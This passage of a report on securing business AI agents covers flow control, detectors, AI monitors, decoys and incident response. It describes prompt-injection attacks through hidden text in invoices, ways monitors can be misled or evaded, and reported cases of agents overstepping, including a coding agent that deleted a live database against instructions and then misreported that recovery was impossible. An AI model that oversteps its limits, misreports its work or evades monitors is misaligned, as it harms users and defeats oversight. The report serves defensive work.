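readers(output) = readers(input 1) ∩ readers(input 2) ∩ …

and the system may send the output only if every recipient is in that set.

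Suppose Barrow asks the agent to write to supplier 2207 about a late payment. The agent reads the invoice and the company's cash forecast to find out why the payment is late.

| Item | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| Invoice | Finance team, supplier 2207 |
| Cash forecast | Finance team, directors |
| Email based on both | Finance team |

Barrow is allowed to read both documents, so an ordinary permission check allows each step. But the supplier isn't allowed to read the forecast, so the gateway blocks the email. It does this even if the email never mentions the forecast, because the software can't reliably determine which parts of the model's input it used. Barrow could start again with only the invoice, or ask an authorized person to approve that one email.

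Labels can also mark whether a source is trusted. If any input is untrusted, so is the output, and the agent can't use it to decide on an important action. In a case like EchoLeak, the stranger's email would make the whole input untrusted, and the stranger would not be a permitted reader of the internal files. Both would be reasons to block the agent from sending anything, if the system checked every channel through which data could leave.

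The timing of the check also matters. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, give the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step. A system that checks only what the agent has already read would allow the call and detect the problem afterwards. Before the tool reads anything, their system works out what label the call would produce and blocks the call.

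The main practical difficulty is that labels only get stricter. Eventually every item carries every label and tracking them is pointless, a problem that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion. An agent that has read widely may be unable to send anything to anyone.

To slow this down, Kravchenko and colleagues let an agent start a temporary copy of itself to read a risky document. The copy can return only an answer from a fixed set, such as "approved" or "rejected", and the main agent keeps its old label. A hijacked copy could still choose the wrong answer. Kolluri and colleagues also address the problem, by letting a person vouch for a source. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, the person can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. They deliberately don't let people clear confidential data this way, because whether a disclosure is appropriate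 depends too much on the situation.

### How well flow control works in tests

In four recent systems, flow control stopped nearly all the attacks that researchers tried. The systems differ much more in how much useful work the AI can still do.

| System | Attacks or leaks with the system on | Useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Prudentia (Kolluri and colleagues) | No successful attacks on simulated websites | 59.1% of office-type tasks completed without human approval, against 24.3% for a basic agent |
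| SPA (Girrens and Wang) | 0% of attacks succeeded on single requests and 0.2% on linked ones | Tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0% on single requests and from 62.5% to 35.3% on linked ones |
| APPA (Kravchenko and colleagues) | No successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs | 64.2% to 91% of tasks completed |
| FlowSeal (Shim and colleagues) | 0% to 3.3% of protected items leaked | 72.4% of ordinary tasks completed, against 75.9% for the best alternative |

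The results for Prudentia and SPA seem to conflict because they rely on different comparisons. Girrens and Wang count a task as failed if the flow rules block it. Kolluri and colleagues compare their system with an agent that must ask a person before every important action, as many real agents do. With one of the models they tested, that agent needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. Adding flow control reduced this to 32, and an earlier Microsoft system, FIDES, needed 19. People often approve requests without reading them, so this reduction in approvals may be the strongest practical argument for flow control.

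SPA's losses came mainly from tasks that required the agent to act on outside information. Paying an invoice is such a task, so the wholesaler would need an exception for details it has checked against its own register.

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, show why checks on sharing private data belong outside the model. They tested a defence that gives the model detailed written rules for obtaining consent before it shares such data. Attacks that the defence's designers had anticipated extracted 1.9% to 3.0% of the protected items, but three new attacks extracted 43.8% to 75.6%. The model often failed to detect that it was sharing private data, so it didn't apply the rules. FlowSeal, which runs outside the model, checks every attempt to write or share, even when the model has not detected private data. Against one of the new attacks, it cut leaks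 from 52.2% to 0.5%. FlowSeal uses a model of its own to compare each output with the protected records, but that model doesn't see the attacker's conversation.

No successful attacks in 1,320 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.23%, by the same arithmetic as for a clean audit sample, and that limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. The labels were also unusually good. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, marked as untrusted every data field that the test's attacks targeted. A real company doesn't know which fields an attacker will choose, and many of its files have no label at all. On the other hand, Kolluri and colleagues used models from 2025, and newer ones would probably complete more tasks under the same rules.

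### When harmless facts combine

Flow control gives a result the strictest label among its sources. That label is too weak when the combined information is more sensitive than any single source.

Suppose the wholesaler pays a medical clinic for staff appointments. The clinic's invoice lists dates but no names, and the finance team may read it. The staff calendar shows who was away each day, and everyone may read it. If Barrow asks the agent who was away on the dates in the invoice, the answer could reveal that a particular colleague is having treatment. The finance team may read both sources, so the flow rule allows Barrow to see the answer, although nobody decided that the finance team should know about colleagues' health.

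Pieces of information that are harmless separately can be sensitive when combined. Security researchers call this aggregation, or the mosaic effect. People could always combine information by hand, but an agent makes this quick and may do it without anyone intending to. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) presents 1,000 test cases in which only the combination of tool results is sensitive. Dividing the data among agents doesn't solve the problem. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), each agent held only part of the information, such as a table linking ID numbers to names or to products, but someone who questioned several agents could still combine the parts.

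The company can't label every dangerous combination in advance. Barrow's 54,000 items form about 1.5 billion pairs, before counting groups of three or more, and an agent may find new sources while it works. Whether a combination is dangerous also depends on what the reader already knows, which the company can't see. And sometimes the task requires combining such items, as when a personnel manager has a good reason to compare absences with clinic bills.

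*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research, finds that this kind of leak is the one that controls on single steps address least. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) calls the problem "genuinely unsolved in the general case". It cites an attack that split forbidden requests into harmless-looking parts and succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

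A company can get partial protection by forbidding combinations it already knows to be dangerous and by recording which sources contributed to each answer so that someone can check later. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* also describes a monitor that raised compliance with written policies from 48% to 93% by tracking how each result depends on earlier ones. But someone has to think of a combination before they can write a policy against it. For the invoice agent, the simplest measure is to give it no access to the staff calendar, which it doesn't need to pay suppliers.

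## Detecting improper activity from the records

Limits on actions and data still allow some steps that the company would not want. For example, the invoice agent is allowed to draft payments, so it can draft one for goods that never arrived. To catch such cases, the company needs detectors, which are programs that check the records and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. A detector can miss a harmful action or raise a false alarm about a harmless one, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

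### Rules on single events

The simplest detector takes one record at a time and compares its fields with fixed conditions. If they match, it sends an alarm that names the rule and the record. The wholesaler could start with alarms for these events:

- The agent requests a tool that is not on its list.
- Somebody changes the agent's standing instructions or turns off its log.
- The agent's account logs in from a machine other than its own server.
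- The agent drafts a payment above £10,000.

Detection rules are fast, need little computing power and are easy to audit, and they work best when the harmful event has a fixed pattern. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber monitors AI agents on its employees' laptops. One rule flags text in prompts that resembles a password or access key. Of the 212 different credentials it flagged, 206 were real.

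However, rules detect only the activity that somebody anticipated. The £4,180 draft to the account ending 7702 has a normal amount, a known supplier and the usual tool, so none of the four rules above would flag it. Rules also miss an anticipated action when it takes a different form. For example, a rule that matches delete commands won't flag a script that empties the files instead.

### Rules on sequences

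A sequence rule checks all of a run's records in time order. When the first event in the rule occurs, the detector stores the run's trace ID. If the second event follows in the same run, the detector raises an alarm with both records attached. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads sensitive data and then sends data out.

For the invoice agent, a useful rule would start when the gateway refuses a draft because the account number differs from the supplier register. If the agent then tries to edit the register, or drafts a payment to the same account under another supplier's name, someone should look at the run immediately. Another rule could cover the agent reading the cash forecast and then emailing an outside address.

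Sequence rules can also detect agents that are stuck in a loop. Wang and colleagues describe a method that does this by looking for repeated calls with similar content. Jared Phipps of JetStream Security, which sells software for governing agents, says in IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* that a rogue agent is more often caught in a loop than carrying out an attack.

These rules depend on every record having the right trace ID. They also miss a sequence that spans two runs, such as when an agent with a memory reads a price list on Monday and emails it on Tuesday. The wholesaler could extend the rule to cover a week, but its agent reads confidential data every day. If the agent also wrote to suppliers every day, the rule would flag almost all its work.

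### Comparison with usual behaviour

A behavioural baseline is a description of what an agent normally does, which software calculates from its past records. The detector compares new activity with the baseline and produces a score. For a simple count, the score can be

z = (today's count − average count) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how much the count usually varies. Suppose the invoice agent drafts an average of 48 payments a day with a standard deviation of 8. A day with 80 drafts scores (80 − 48) / 8 = 4. If the wholesaler has set the alarm at 3, it gets an alarm, while a day with 60 drafts scores 1.5 and passes.

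This suits the invoice agent, whose work hardly varies, but is less suitable for a coding agent, which may use different files and commands in each session. Some detectors compare whole runs with templates of normal behaviour, but *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) notes that one of them, TraceAegis, needs labelled templates for each scenario. Providing these is feasible for an agent with one job but probably not for a general assistant.

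A single fraudulent invoice hardly changes the daily count, so the wholesaler should also check for new values, such as an account number it has never paid. This would catch the account ending 7702, but it would also raise an alarm for every genuine new supplier.

Detection also depends on which past activity is used as the baseline. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company's network and found that baselines that ignored the time of day raised alarms about nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 cases of unusual data copying. Baselines that accounted for it helped find 29 of 39 cases of large-scale data theft, with no extra false alarms. The wholesaler could similarly compare the last day of a month with earlier month-ends.

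*From Noise to Signal* (2026) warns that baselines may lose sensitivity when abnormal behaviour continues for a long time, because the software comes to treat it as normal. If the agent had been overpaying one supplier since its first week, a baseline would flag a correct payment as unusual. A new model may also change the agent's behaviour, so the wholesaler should check a sample of runs by hand before calculating a new baseline.

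### A second AI model as a monitor

Some actions are improper only because they don't fit the task, so detecting them requires the user's request as well as the agent's activity record. An AI monitor is a second language model that receives both, along with instructions on what to look for. It returns a verdict, such as "harmless", "suspicious" or "harmful", usually with a reason. The software can then block the action or alert a person, depending on the set-up.

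Suppose an invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to copy competing suppliers' prices into the payment reference. The account number and amount are correct, and the wholesaler has no rule about prices in references. A monitor could flag the payment because Barrow asked only for payments, and they don't require competitors' prices in the reference. It could also miss the problem, or flag an ordinary reference by mistake.

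Anthropic has measured both false positives and false negatives for the automatic check in Claude Code, which has two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, the second stage examines the same material more carefully.

| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
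| Harmful actions missed, in 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 6.6% | 17% |
| Harmful actions missed, in 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets more harmful actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change is not permission to overwrite its history. The 17% figure is rough because it is based on only 52 cases, though these come from real work.

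### Decoys

A decoy, or honeytoken, is a fake item that no legitimate task should use, so any use of it is suspicious. *PHANTOM* (2026) lists the classic kinds as fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. The wholesaler could add an invented supplier to its register and raise an alarm if the agent drafts a payment to it. A lookup alone should not trigger the alarm, because an ordinary search may return the fake supplier among the real ones.

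*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a decoy for AI agents. The software that calls the tools keeps the real credentials, and the model sees only fake ones. If a fake password later appears in an email or an answer, the model has leaked it, but no real password has been exposed.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys on attacking agents in a small lab. The agents tried to export protected records from a mock service that leaked its real access key on a forgotten page. In two early sessions, the agent ignored the decoys placed elsewhere and used the real key. Ghifiardi then ran 20 sessions, with a different model, for each of three set-ups:

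| Set-up | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the system detected the agent and cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key still exposed | 20 | 0 |
| Page removed | 0 | 0 |
| Decoy key in place of the real one | 0 | 19 |

Removing the page prevented the theft as well as the decoy did, so the decoy helped only by revealing the attacker. A decoy should therefore be placed where an intruder is likely to look, and the weakness still needs to be fixed.

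Decoys also work only if honest users leave them alone, which AI agents may not do. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the decoy and lost its access. The test used small models and only one mock service, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. Still, the case suggests that a decoy alarm is a strong reason to pause an agent and investigate, but not proof of an attack.

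### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector mostly raises false alarms when harmful actions are rare. If *h* is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful actions that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

*hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

Suppose a large company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful actions and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. A second check then keeps 95% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones.

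| Stage | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| All actions in a day | 10 | 999,990 |
| After the first check | 9 | about 1,000 |
| After the second check | about 8.6 | about 10 |

After the first check, fewer than 1% of the alarms are real, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 83 hours of staff time a day. After the second check, 46% of the alarms are real, and reviewing them takes about an hour and a half a day.

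Axelsson (1999) used this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* to show that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's performance. In the example, catching all ten harmful actions instead of nine would barely change the share of alarms that are real, while halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double it.

The second check works this well only if the two checks make their errors independently. But the 1,000 harmless actions that reach the second check have already looked suspicious once, perhaps because they were part of a month-end rush, and may well look suspicious again. If the second check kept 10% of them instead of 1%, about 100 false alarms would remain and only 8% of all alarms would be real.

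Canale's simulation suggests that the second check would work less well than in the example. When a language model reviewed alarms from other detectors, it removed about 90% of the false ones but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks those detectors had found. At these rates, the company in the example would be left with about 100 false alarms and five or six real ones.

Canale also compared the detectors under a limit of ten false alarms a day, to reflect how little time analysts have. The simulated network produced about 415,000 log entries a day and included 26 types of attack.

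| Method | Attacks found at its normal setting | False alarms a day at that setting | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on single events | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Learned order of events | 58% | 14,000 | 4% |
| Behavioural baselines | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Rules using several records, with exceptions for known harmless activity | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Those rules and baselines combined, across linked accounts and systems | 71% | 19 | 71% |

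Single-event rules look best only if the work of reading their alarms is ignored. Adding exceptions greatly reduces false alarms, since the rules in the fourth row raised 4,310 a day without exceptions. However, tuning works mainly for known problems. On attack types that Canale added after tuning the rules, the rules' detection rate fell from 85% to 22%.

The simulation covers attacks on a cloud company's whole infrastructure, not only misbehavior by AI agents, and its logs are unusually complete. On one set of real login records, Canale's systems found almost nothing within the limit. The ranking of methods is therefore more useful than the percentages.

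False alarms are much easier for the wholesaler to handle. Its agent makes about 52,000 tool calls a year, so a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce about one false alarm a week. Nearly all its alarms might still be false, but a clerk can easily check one a week. A small company can therefore use more sensitive detectors than a large one.

### A cheap gate before an AI auditor

Having a language model check every action is slow and expensive, so Zhang and colleagues, in their October 2026 study, used a rule-based gate to choose which pending actions to check. The gate applies rules about single events and sequences of events. An AI auditor examines each selected action, along with the task and the agent's recent records, before the action goes ahead. The system flags a run after one "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones, then blocks the action and stops the agent.

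The language model that acts as the auditor also writes the rules and its own instructions. It starts with one broad rule and revises it after seeing which harmful runs the system missed and which safe runs it flagged. The researchers accept a revision only if it raises the score

J = detection rate − false-alarm rate − 0.1 × (audit cost / initial audit cost).

The data come from OpenAgentSafety, a public set of simulated office tasks in which agents use files, a browser, a command line and a chat with coworkers. Some of the coworkers press the agents to do something unsafe. Zhang and colleagues replayed recorded runs by four older models, keeping the 303 runs on which a rule-based checker and an AI judge agreed about whether the outcome was safe. They used about half for development and tested the system on the other 149, of which 81 were unsafe.

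| Method | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI audit of every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate cut token use by 69% and halved the false alarms, but it missed more unsafe runs. The full audit had detected ten of the runs that the gated audit missed. In five of them, the gate skipped the decisive action, including two browser clicks that the record identified only by number. In the other five, the auditor received the action but rated it as less serious than it was. The researchers tuned the auditor's instructions together with the gate, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

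They also tested two simulated groups of agents, one under pressure to reveal a secret key and the other to destroy a data store. The auditor detected all 20 attack runs and flagged none of the 20 harmless ones, both with and without the gate. The gate reduced token use by 82% and 86%. These results are encouraging, but the harmless runs did not include legitimate sensitive operations, which are the hardest to tell from attacks.

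The main detection rate also needs a correction because the researchers counted a detection whenever the model provider's safety filter refused to process a record. These refusals account for 14 of the tuned system's 59 detections, and without them the rate could be as low as 55.6%. In one case, the refusal depended on the word "silently" in the task. Treating refusals as alarms is sensible, but the company then has to handle unexplained alarms.

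The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. It is based on four false alarms in 68 safe runs, and in a separate validation set it was 24.2%. More importantly, over half the test runs were unsafe, a higher share than any company should expect. If ten of 10,000 daily runs were harmful, a system with the reported rates would catch about seven and flag about 590 harmless runs.

The wholesaler has only about 16 runs a day, so it could audit every action. At the reported rates, this would cause about two false alarms a day, compared with one for the gated system. For this company, the gate's main benefit would be fewer interruptions.

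### Results at Uber

Uber's system also works in two stages, but both use AI models. A quick check dismisses clearly harmless activity, and a slower one investigates the rest by reading tools' source code, company policies and descriptions of known attacks. When Li and colleagues described the system, it had run for over ten months and covered more than 7,200 computers and 10,000 agent sessions a day.

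The company built a test from its own experience, with 42 attacks and 260 harmless tasks. Its system found 28 of the attacks and raised no false alarms. On average, each task cost 2.4 cents and took 18.5 seconds. Three other detectors each found 8 to 17 attacks and flagged 30 to 40 harmless tasks. Sending everything to the slower check raised detection from 67% to about 80%, but caused two false alarms and cost 29% more. The system was weakest at finding misuse of permissions, where it caught one attack in five. The invoice agent's problems may often be of this kind.

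In real use at Uber, 49% of the alarms that analysts reviewed were false, 17% came from legitimate activity such as the company's own security testing, and 34% were real problems, mostly exposed credentials. Many of the false alarms came from long sessions with large amounts of code, which are hard to judge. These results are consistent with the test, which produced no false alarms in 260 tasks. By the usual calculation for a sample with none, the true rate could still be as high as 1.1%, or about 115 false alarms a day at Uber's volume.

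About one in three alarms was a real problem, which is good compared with the base-rate example, but Li and colleagues don't know how many harmful sessions the system missed in real use. Staff also had too many credential alarms to review by hand, and the credentials had often already left the company. Uber therefore began using the simple text rule described earlier to block credentials before the prompt is sent.

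### Whether one AI model can watch another

AI monitors have an advantage over human reviewers because they can read every record and don't get tired. In Anthropic's tests, the monitor's block rate stayed level however long the session lasted, unlike the human testers' refusal rate. A monitor can also flag activity that no written rule covers.

The main objection is that a monitor may share the weaknesses of the agent it watches, so the same hidden text could mislead both. The agent's explanation can also persuade the monitor. Connor Tabarrok of Equistamp, which evaluates AI safety, warns in IT Brew that attackers can also target monitors. According to the same article, safety researchers worry that future models may stop reasoning in readable language, which would make them harder to monitor.

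A company can reduce the problem by limiting what the monitor reads. Anthropic's monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Hidden text in a document therefore can't reach the monitor directly, and the agent can't persuade it through explanations. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the monitor did worse on cases of agents overstepping. Removing the user's messages as well led to the fewest misses, but the monitor then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

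With this approach, the invoice agent's monitor can't detect that the account ending 7702 is wrong, because it receives only Barrow's request and the draft, and the correct number was in a tool result. Ordinary code could solve this by looking up the correct number in the register and giving it to the monitor separately, without the text of the invoice.

Using a different vendor's model as the monitor may also help, but the company should give both models the same known bad runs to test whether they make different mistakes. It should also limit the monitor's authority. In Canale's best system, serious alarms went straight to analysts, and the model could dismiss others only under fixed conditions. The system kept alarms for 61% of attacks, with 5.8 false alarms a day. The model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to its judgement, but it dismissed four in three new simulations.

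The objection is therefore a good reason to combine an AI monitor with other checks rather than do without one. The wholesaler should keep its fixed rules for bank details and amounts, and use a monitor to look for problems those rules don't cover.

### How quickly companies notice

Delinea (2026) surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders in eight countries, at organisations that use AI and have at least 500 employees. In the results, published on 29 September, 87% said AI tools or agents had accessed sensitive data beyond their intended scope in the past year. Fewer than one in five detected this as it happened, and 55% took a day or longer.

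Delinea sells access-control products, including software that checks what AI agents do as they act, so it benefits if detection looks slow. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, respondents "reported or suspected" the access, which suggests that the 87% includes unconfirmed cases. But the detection times cover only incidents that somebody eventually noticed, and some employees who saw an AI tool access more than expected never reported it, so the true delays could be longer.

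Greene of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, cites a 2026 survey in which 68% of organisations detected identity attacks within 24 hours. In Delinea's survey, at most 45% noticed within a day that an AI system had exceeded its scope. The surveys had different respondents and questions, but slower detection is plausible when an agent uses valid access.

In a separate survey on finance applications, published on 27 October, Delinea (2026) polled 879 finance leaders whose organisations use AI in critical business applications. Of these, 84% reported at least one AI-related problem in the past year, including incorrect transactions and actions that nobody could trace or explain. The published summary does not give detection times.

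Uber's software collects records from employees' computers once an hour, but even that could be too slow for the invoice agent. Barrow approved the £4,180 draft 17 minutes after the agent created it, so an alarm based on hourly records could easily arrive after the approval. The wholesaler should therefore check bank details as soon as each draft appears, and can leave the comparison with the agent's usual behaviour until the evening.

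## Stopping an agent and investigating afterwards

An alarm limits the damage only if somebody can stop the agent. Suppose that at 09:15 the wholesaler gets an alarm about the £4,180 draft to the account ending 7702, while the invoice agent is still processing the other invoices. The response has eight steps.

| Step | At the wholesaler | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | Refuse all its tool calls at the gateway | Calls already sent, and other routes |
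| End its session | Sign it out of the mailbox and the accounting system | Tokens it can use to sign in again |
| Revoke credentials | Cancel its tokens and keys, and those of `supplier-checker` | Tokens that systems accept without asking the identity provider |
| Block network routes | Cut the connections of the agent's server | Work already waiting in another system |
| Preserve evidence | Copy the run's records, the invoice and the agent's settings | Records that a vendor holds |
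| Reverse changes | Cancel the drafts and restore altered entries | Money and data that have left the company |
| Notify those affected | Tell the bank, the supplier and any vendor involved | People nobody yet knows about |
| Test before restarting | Run the same invoice through the repaired system | Failures of a different kind |

The order is only a guide. If Barrow has already approved the payment, somebody should phone the bank first, because the chance of getting money back falls quickly. The agent should be paused before its session ends, because many agents run in temporary workspaces, and the software deletes these and the evidence in them when the session closes.

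The pause also has to work from outside the model, because typing "stop" into the chat only adds text to the model's input. Any clerk at the wholesaler should be able to pause the invoice agent without asking a manager, since a mistaken pause does little more than delay a batch of invoices. Pausing an agent that serves customers is more disruptive, so a company might begin by removing only the agent's ability to change things.

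Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. This is a good reason to let the most serious alarms pause an agent automatically. According to ExecutiveGov, participants also warned that isolating one machine may not be enough, because an agent can act through many connected services.

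### Why revoking a credential may not stop the agent

When the agent calls the supplier register, the register checks the token's signature and expiry time itself. This is quick, but it doesn't detect whether the identity provider has revoked the agent's access since issuing the token. The provider can refuse to issue new tokens, but the old one works until it expires.

The number of further calls an agent can make is roughly the token's remaining lifetime divided by the time between calls. If the agent makes a call every ten seconds, a token with five minutes left allows 30 more calls, and one with an hour left allows 360.

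The register could instead check the token with the identity provider at every call, a method called token introspection. Revocation then takes effect at the next call, but each call takes a little longer, and the register may stop working if the identity provider goes down. A small company will probably find it easier to use short-lived tokens and also block the agent's account in the accounting system.

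Other kinds of access can also outlast a revocation:

- **Open sessions.** Some applications check a token only at sign-in and then rely on a session of their own.
- **Refresh tokens.** These keep working unless the company cancels them too.
- **Tokens passed on.** Token exchange under RFC 8693 does not tie the new token to the old one, so cancelling the invoice agent's token doesn't necessarily cancel the checker's.
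- **Waiting work.** A payment scheduled for the evening may go out under the accounting system's own authority.
- **Access the agent created.** The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar advises companies to search for new OAuth apps, changed code and notes left for other agents.

Keys from outside providers are a further problem because only the provider that issued a key can cancel it, and it does so at the request of an account holder who may not know about a leak. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises a sponsored article by the identity security company BeyondTrust about a leak at OpenCode, a coding agent service. OpenCode told some customers that their keys for AI providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been exposed from 17 October, affecting 1.4% of users. Customers reported unauthorized charges of up to $1,700 in one night.

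Before anything goes wrong, the company should therefore list every credential an agent can use. BeyondTrust suggests measuring readiness by how quickly a company can produce that list. The wholesaler could time this in a drill, then check that the agent's next call to each system fails.

If the agent software runs on the wholesaler's own server, the wholesaler can also cancel its key for the language model. The agent then can't choose new steps, although a script it has already started may keep running. Blocking the server's network connections deals with most such scripts. The block must cover connections that are already open, since some firewalls apply a new rule only to new ones. If a vendor hosts the agent, the wholesaler can't unplug the server, but it can withdraw the permissions it granted and refuse requests from the vendor's addresses.

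### Preserving the evidence

The investigator needs the records of the run, the invoice as the agent received it, the agent's instructions and the versions of its software and model. The investigator also needs the identity provider's list of issued tokens and the gateway's refused calls, which can reveal attempts that never reached the accounting system. The wholesaler should suspend automatic deletion immediately, copy everything before anyone repairs the system, and store a hash of each copy.

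If a vendor holds part of the record, the wholesaler should ask for it the same day, giving the trace ID and the exact period. It should also ask the vendor to keep the model version available, because otherwise nobody can repeat the run to find the cause.

Companies often run agents on single-use machines, which are deleted after each task so that nothing harmful carries over to the next. This also destroys any evidence left on the machine. The gateway and the agent software should therefore send their records elsewhere during the run, and an alarm should prevent the machine from being deleted.

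### What can and cannot be undone

Some changes are easy to reverse. Others can only be corrected or compensated for.

| Action | Remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted a payment | Delete the draft | Nothing, if nobody has approved it |
| Changed a supplier's bank details | Restore the old number | Payments made in the meantime |
| Deleted files | Restore a backup | Work lost since the backup |
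| Released a payment | Ask the bank to recall it | The recipient may have moved the money |
| Emailed a confidential file | Ask the recipient to delete it | The recipient may have read or copied it |
| Published software | Withdraw it | Computers that have already installed it |

Restoring a whole backup can also erase legitimate changes. If the agent altered one supplier's entry at 09:14 and a clerk correctly updated another at 10:00, going back to the 09:00 backup would erase both changes. Reversing individual changes avoids this, but it requires the old values, so the audit record should include the value before and after each change.

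The investigator should compile the list of changes from the logs of the affected systems, not from the user's requests. In research also reported by Lebanon24, BeyondTrust counted about 1.28 million commands from coding agents in four weeks, in response to about 132,000 requests. Each request led to nearly ten commands on average, any of which might have changed something.

The agent's own advice on recovery may be wrong. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects, deleted the live database of an application that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. Lemkin had instructed the agent to make no changes, and he discovered the loss himself. According to his posts on X, the agent told him that the data could not be restored, but a rollback worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company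 was starting to separate development databases from live ones automatically. This separation was the missing control, since an instruction to make no changes doesn't remove an agent's ability to make them.

### Testing before a restart

Before turning the agent back on, the company should confirm that the repaired controls would have stopped the incident. For ordinary code, one direct test may be enough. The wholesaler can send the gateway a draft for supplier 2207 with the wrong account number and check that the gateway rejects it, raises an alarm and writes a record. It should run this test on a test copy of the accounting system.

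The model's own behaviour needs repeated tests. If the wholesaler runs the harmful invoice 20 times and the agent never chooses the wrong account, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, by the same calculation as for a clean audit sample. Changing the model's instructions is therefore a much weaker repair than adding a gateway rule.

According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI reran a small set of internal environments in which a model had previously pursued misaligned actions, and its new controls caught far more of those actions. A replay like this can show that a company has fixed a known failure, but an agent may misbehave in a different way next time.

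### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) issued joint guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. It contains ten voluntary practices, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes in five groups.

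| Stage | Main recommendations | What the wholesaler can do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Minimal access, single-use machines, a monitored gateway, drills and a risk assessment before starting | All of these, on a smaller scale |
| Detect | Monitor the model, agent software, machines and network, and test the monitors | Monitor its own systems, and ask the vendor about the model |
| Respond | Keep logs, refused calls and model weights, stop affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke credentials | Everything except keeping the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which the vendor usually holds |
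| Recover | Rebuild from verified versions, test the controls and record the remaining risk | The same for its own software and settings |
| Report | Notify affected parties and the government, and share lessons publicly | Notify its own suppliers and customers, and require notice from its vendors |

Some recommendations are stricter than common practice. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that the agencies want shutdown policies to cover monitor outages and tampering as well as harmful activity. For the wholesaler, this would mean pausing the invoice agent whenever its log stops recording. The agencies also want humans to verify the key facts of an incident and models from a different family to cross-check them. This is sensible because agents often misreport their own work.

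The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on its task or the operator's means of human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, though one event can be both.

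This definition excludes much of what could go wrong at the wholesaler. It could be a control incident if the invoice agent ignored a limit on its own initiative to finish the job. But if the agent followed hidden text in an invoice, the agencies would treat the payment as instructed, as they presumably would if a dishonest clerk had requested it. BeyondTrust objects that the distinction is hard to apply because nobody knows at the start why the agent acted. This is right for the first hour, when the response should be the same in every case. The distinction matters later, because fixing a misbehaving model requires different work from dealing with a poisoned invoice.

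The practices also cover near misses, defined as events that didn't become control incidents but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The Eurasia Review opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues for comparable records of near misses, covering the assignment, the boundary crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. The wholesaler could record these five items whenever its gateway refuses a payment that the agent had no good reason to attempt.

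### Who the practices leave out

The Mitiga executive in TechRadar argues that the practices are written for AI developers and offer too little to the companies whose systems agents reach. By this account, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorized actions between July and October, and about half reached outside parties, none of which was training or evaluating an agent at the time. Under the practices, a developer should revoke credentials "under the organization's control", so an outside company has to find and cancel any access an agent gained to that company's systems.

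The agencies say their practices are mainly for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the document also addresses credentials to some extent, by referring to a NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens.

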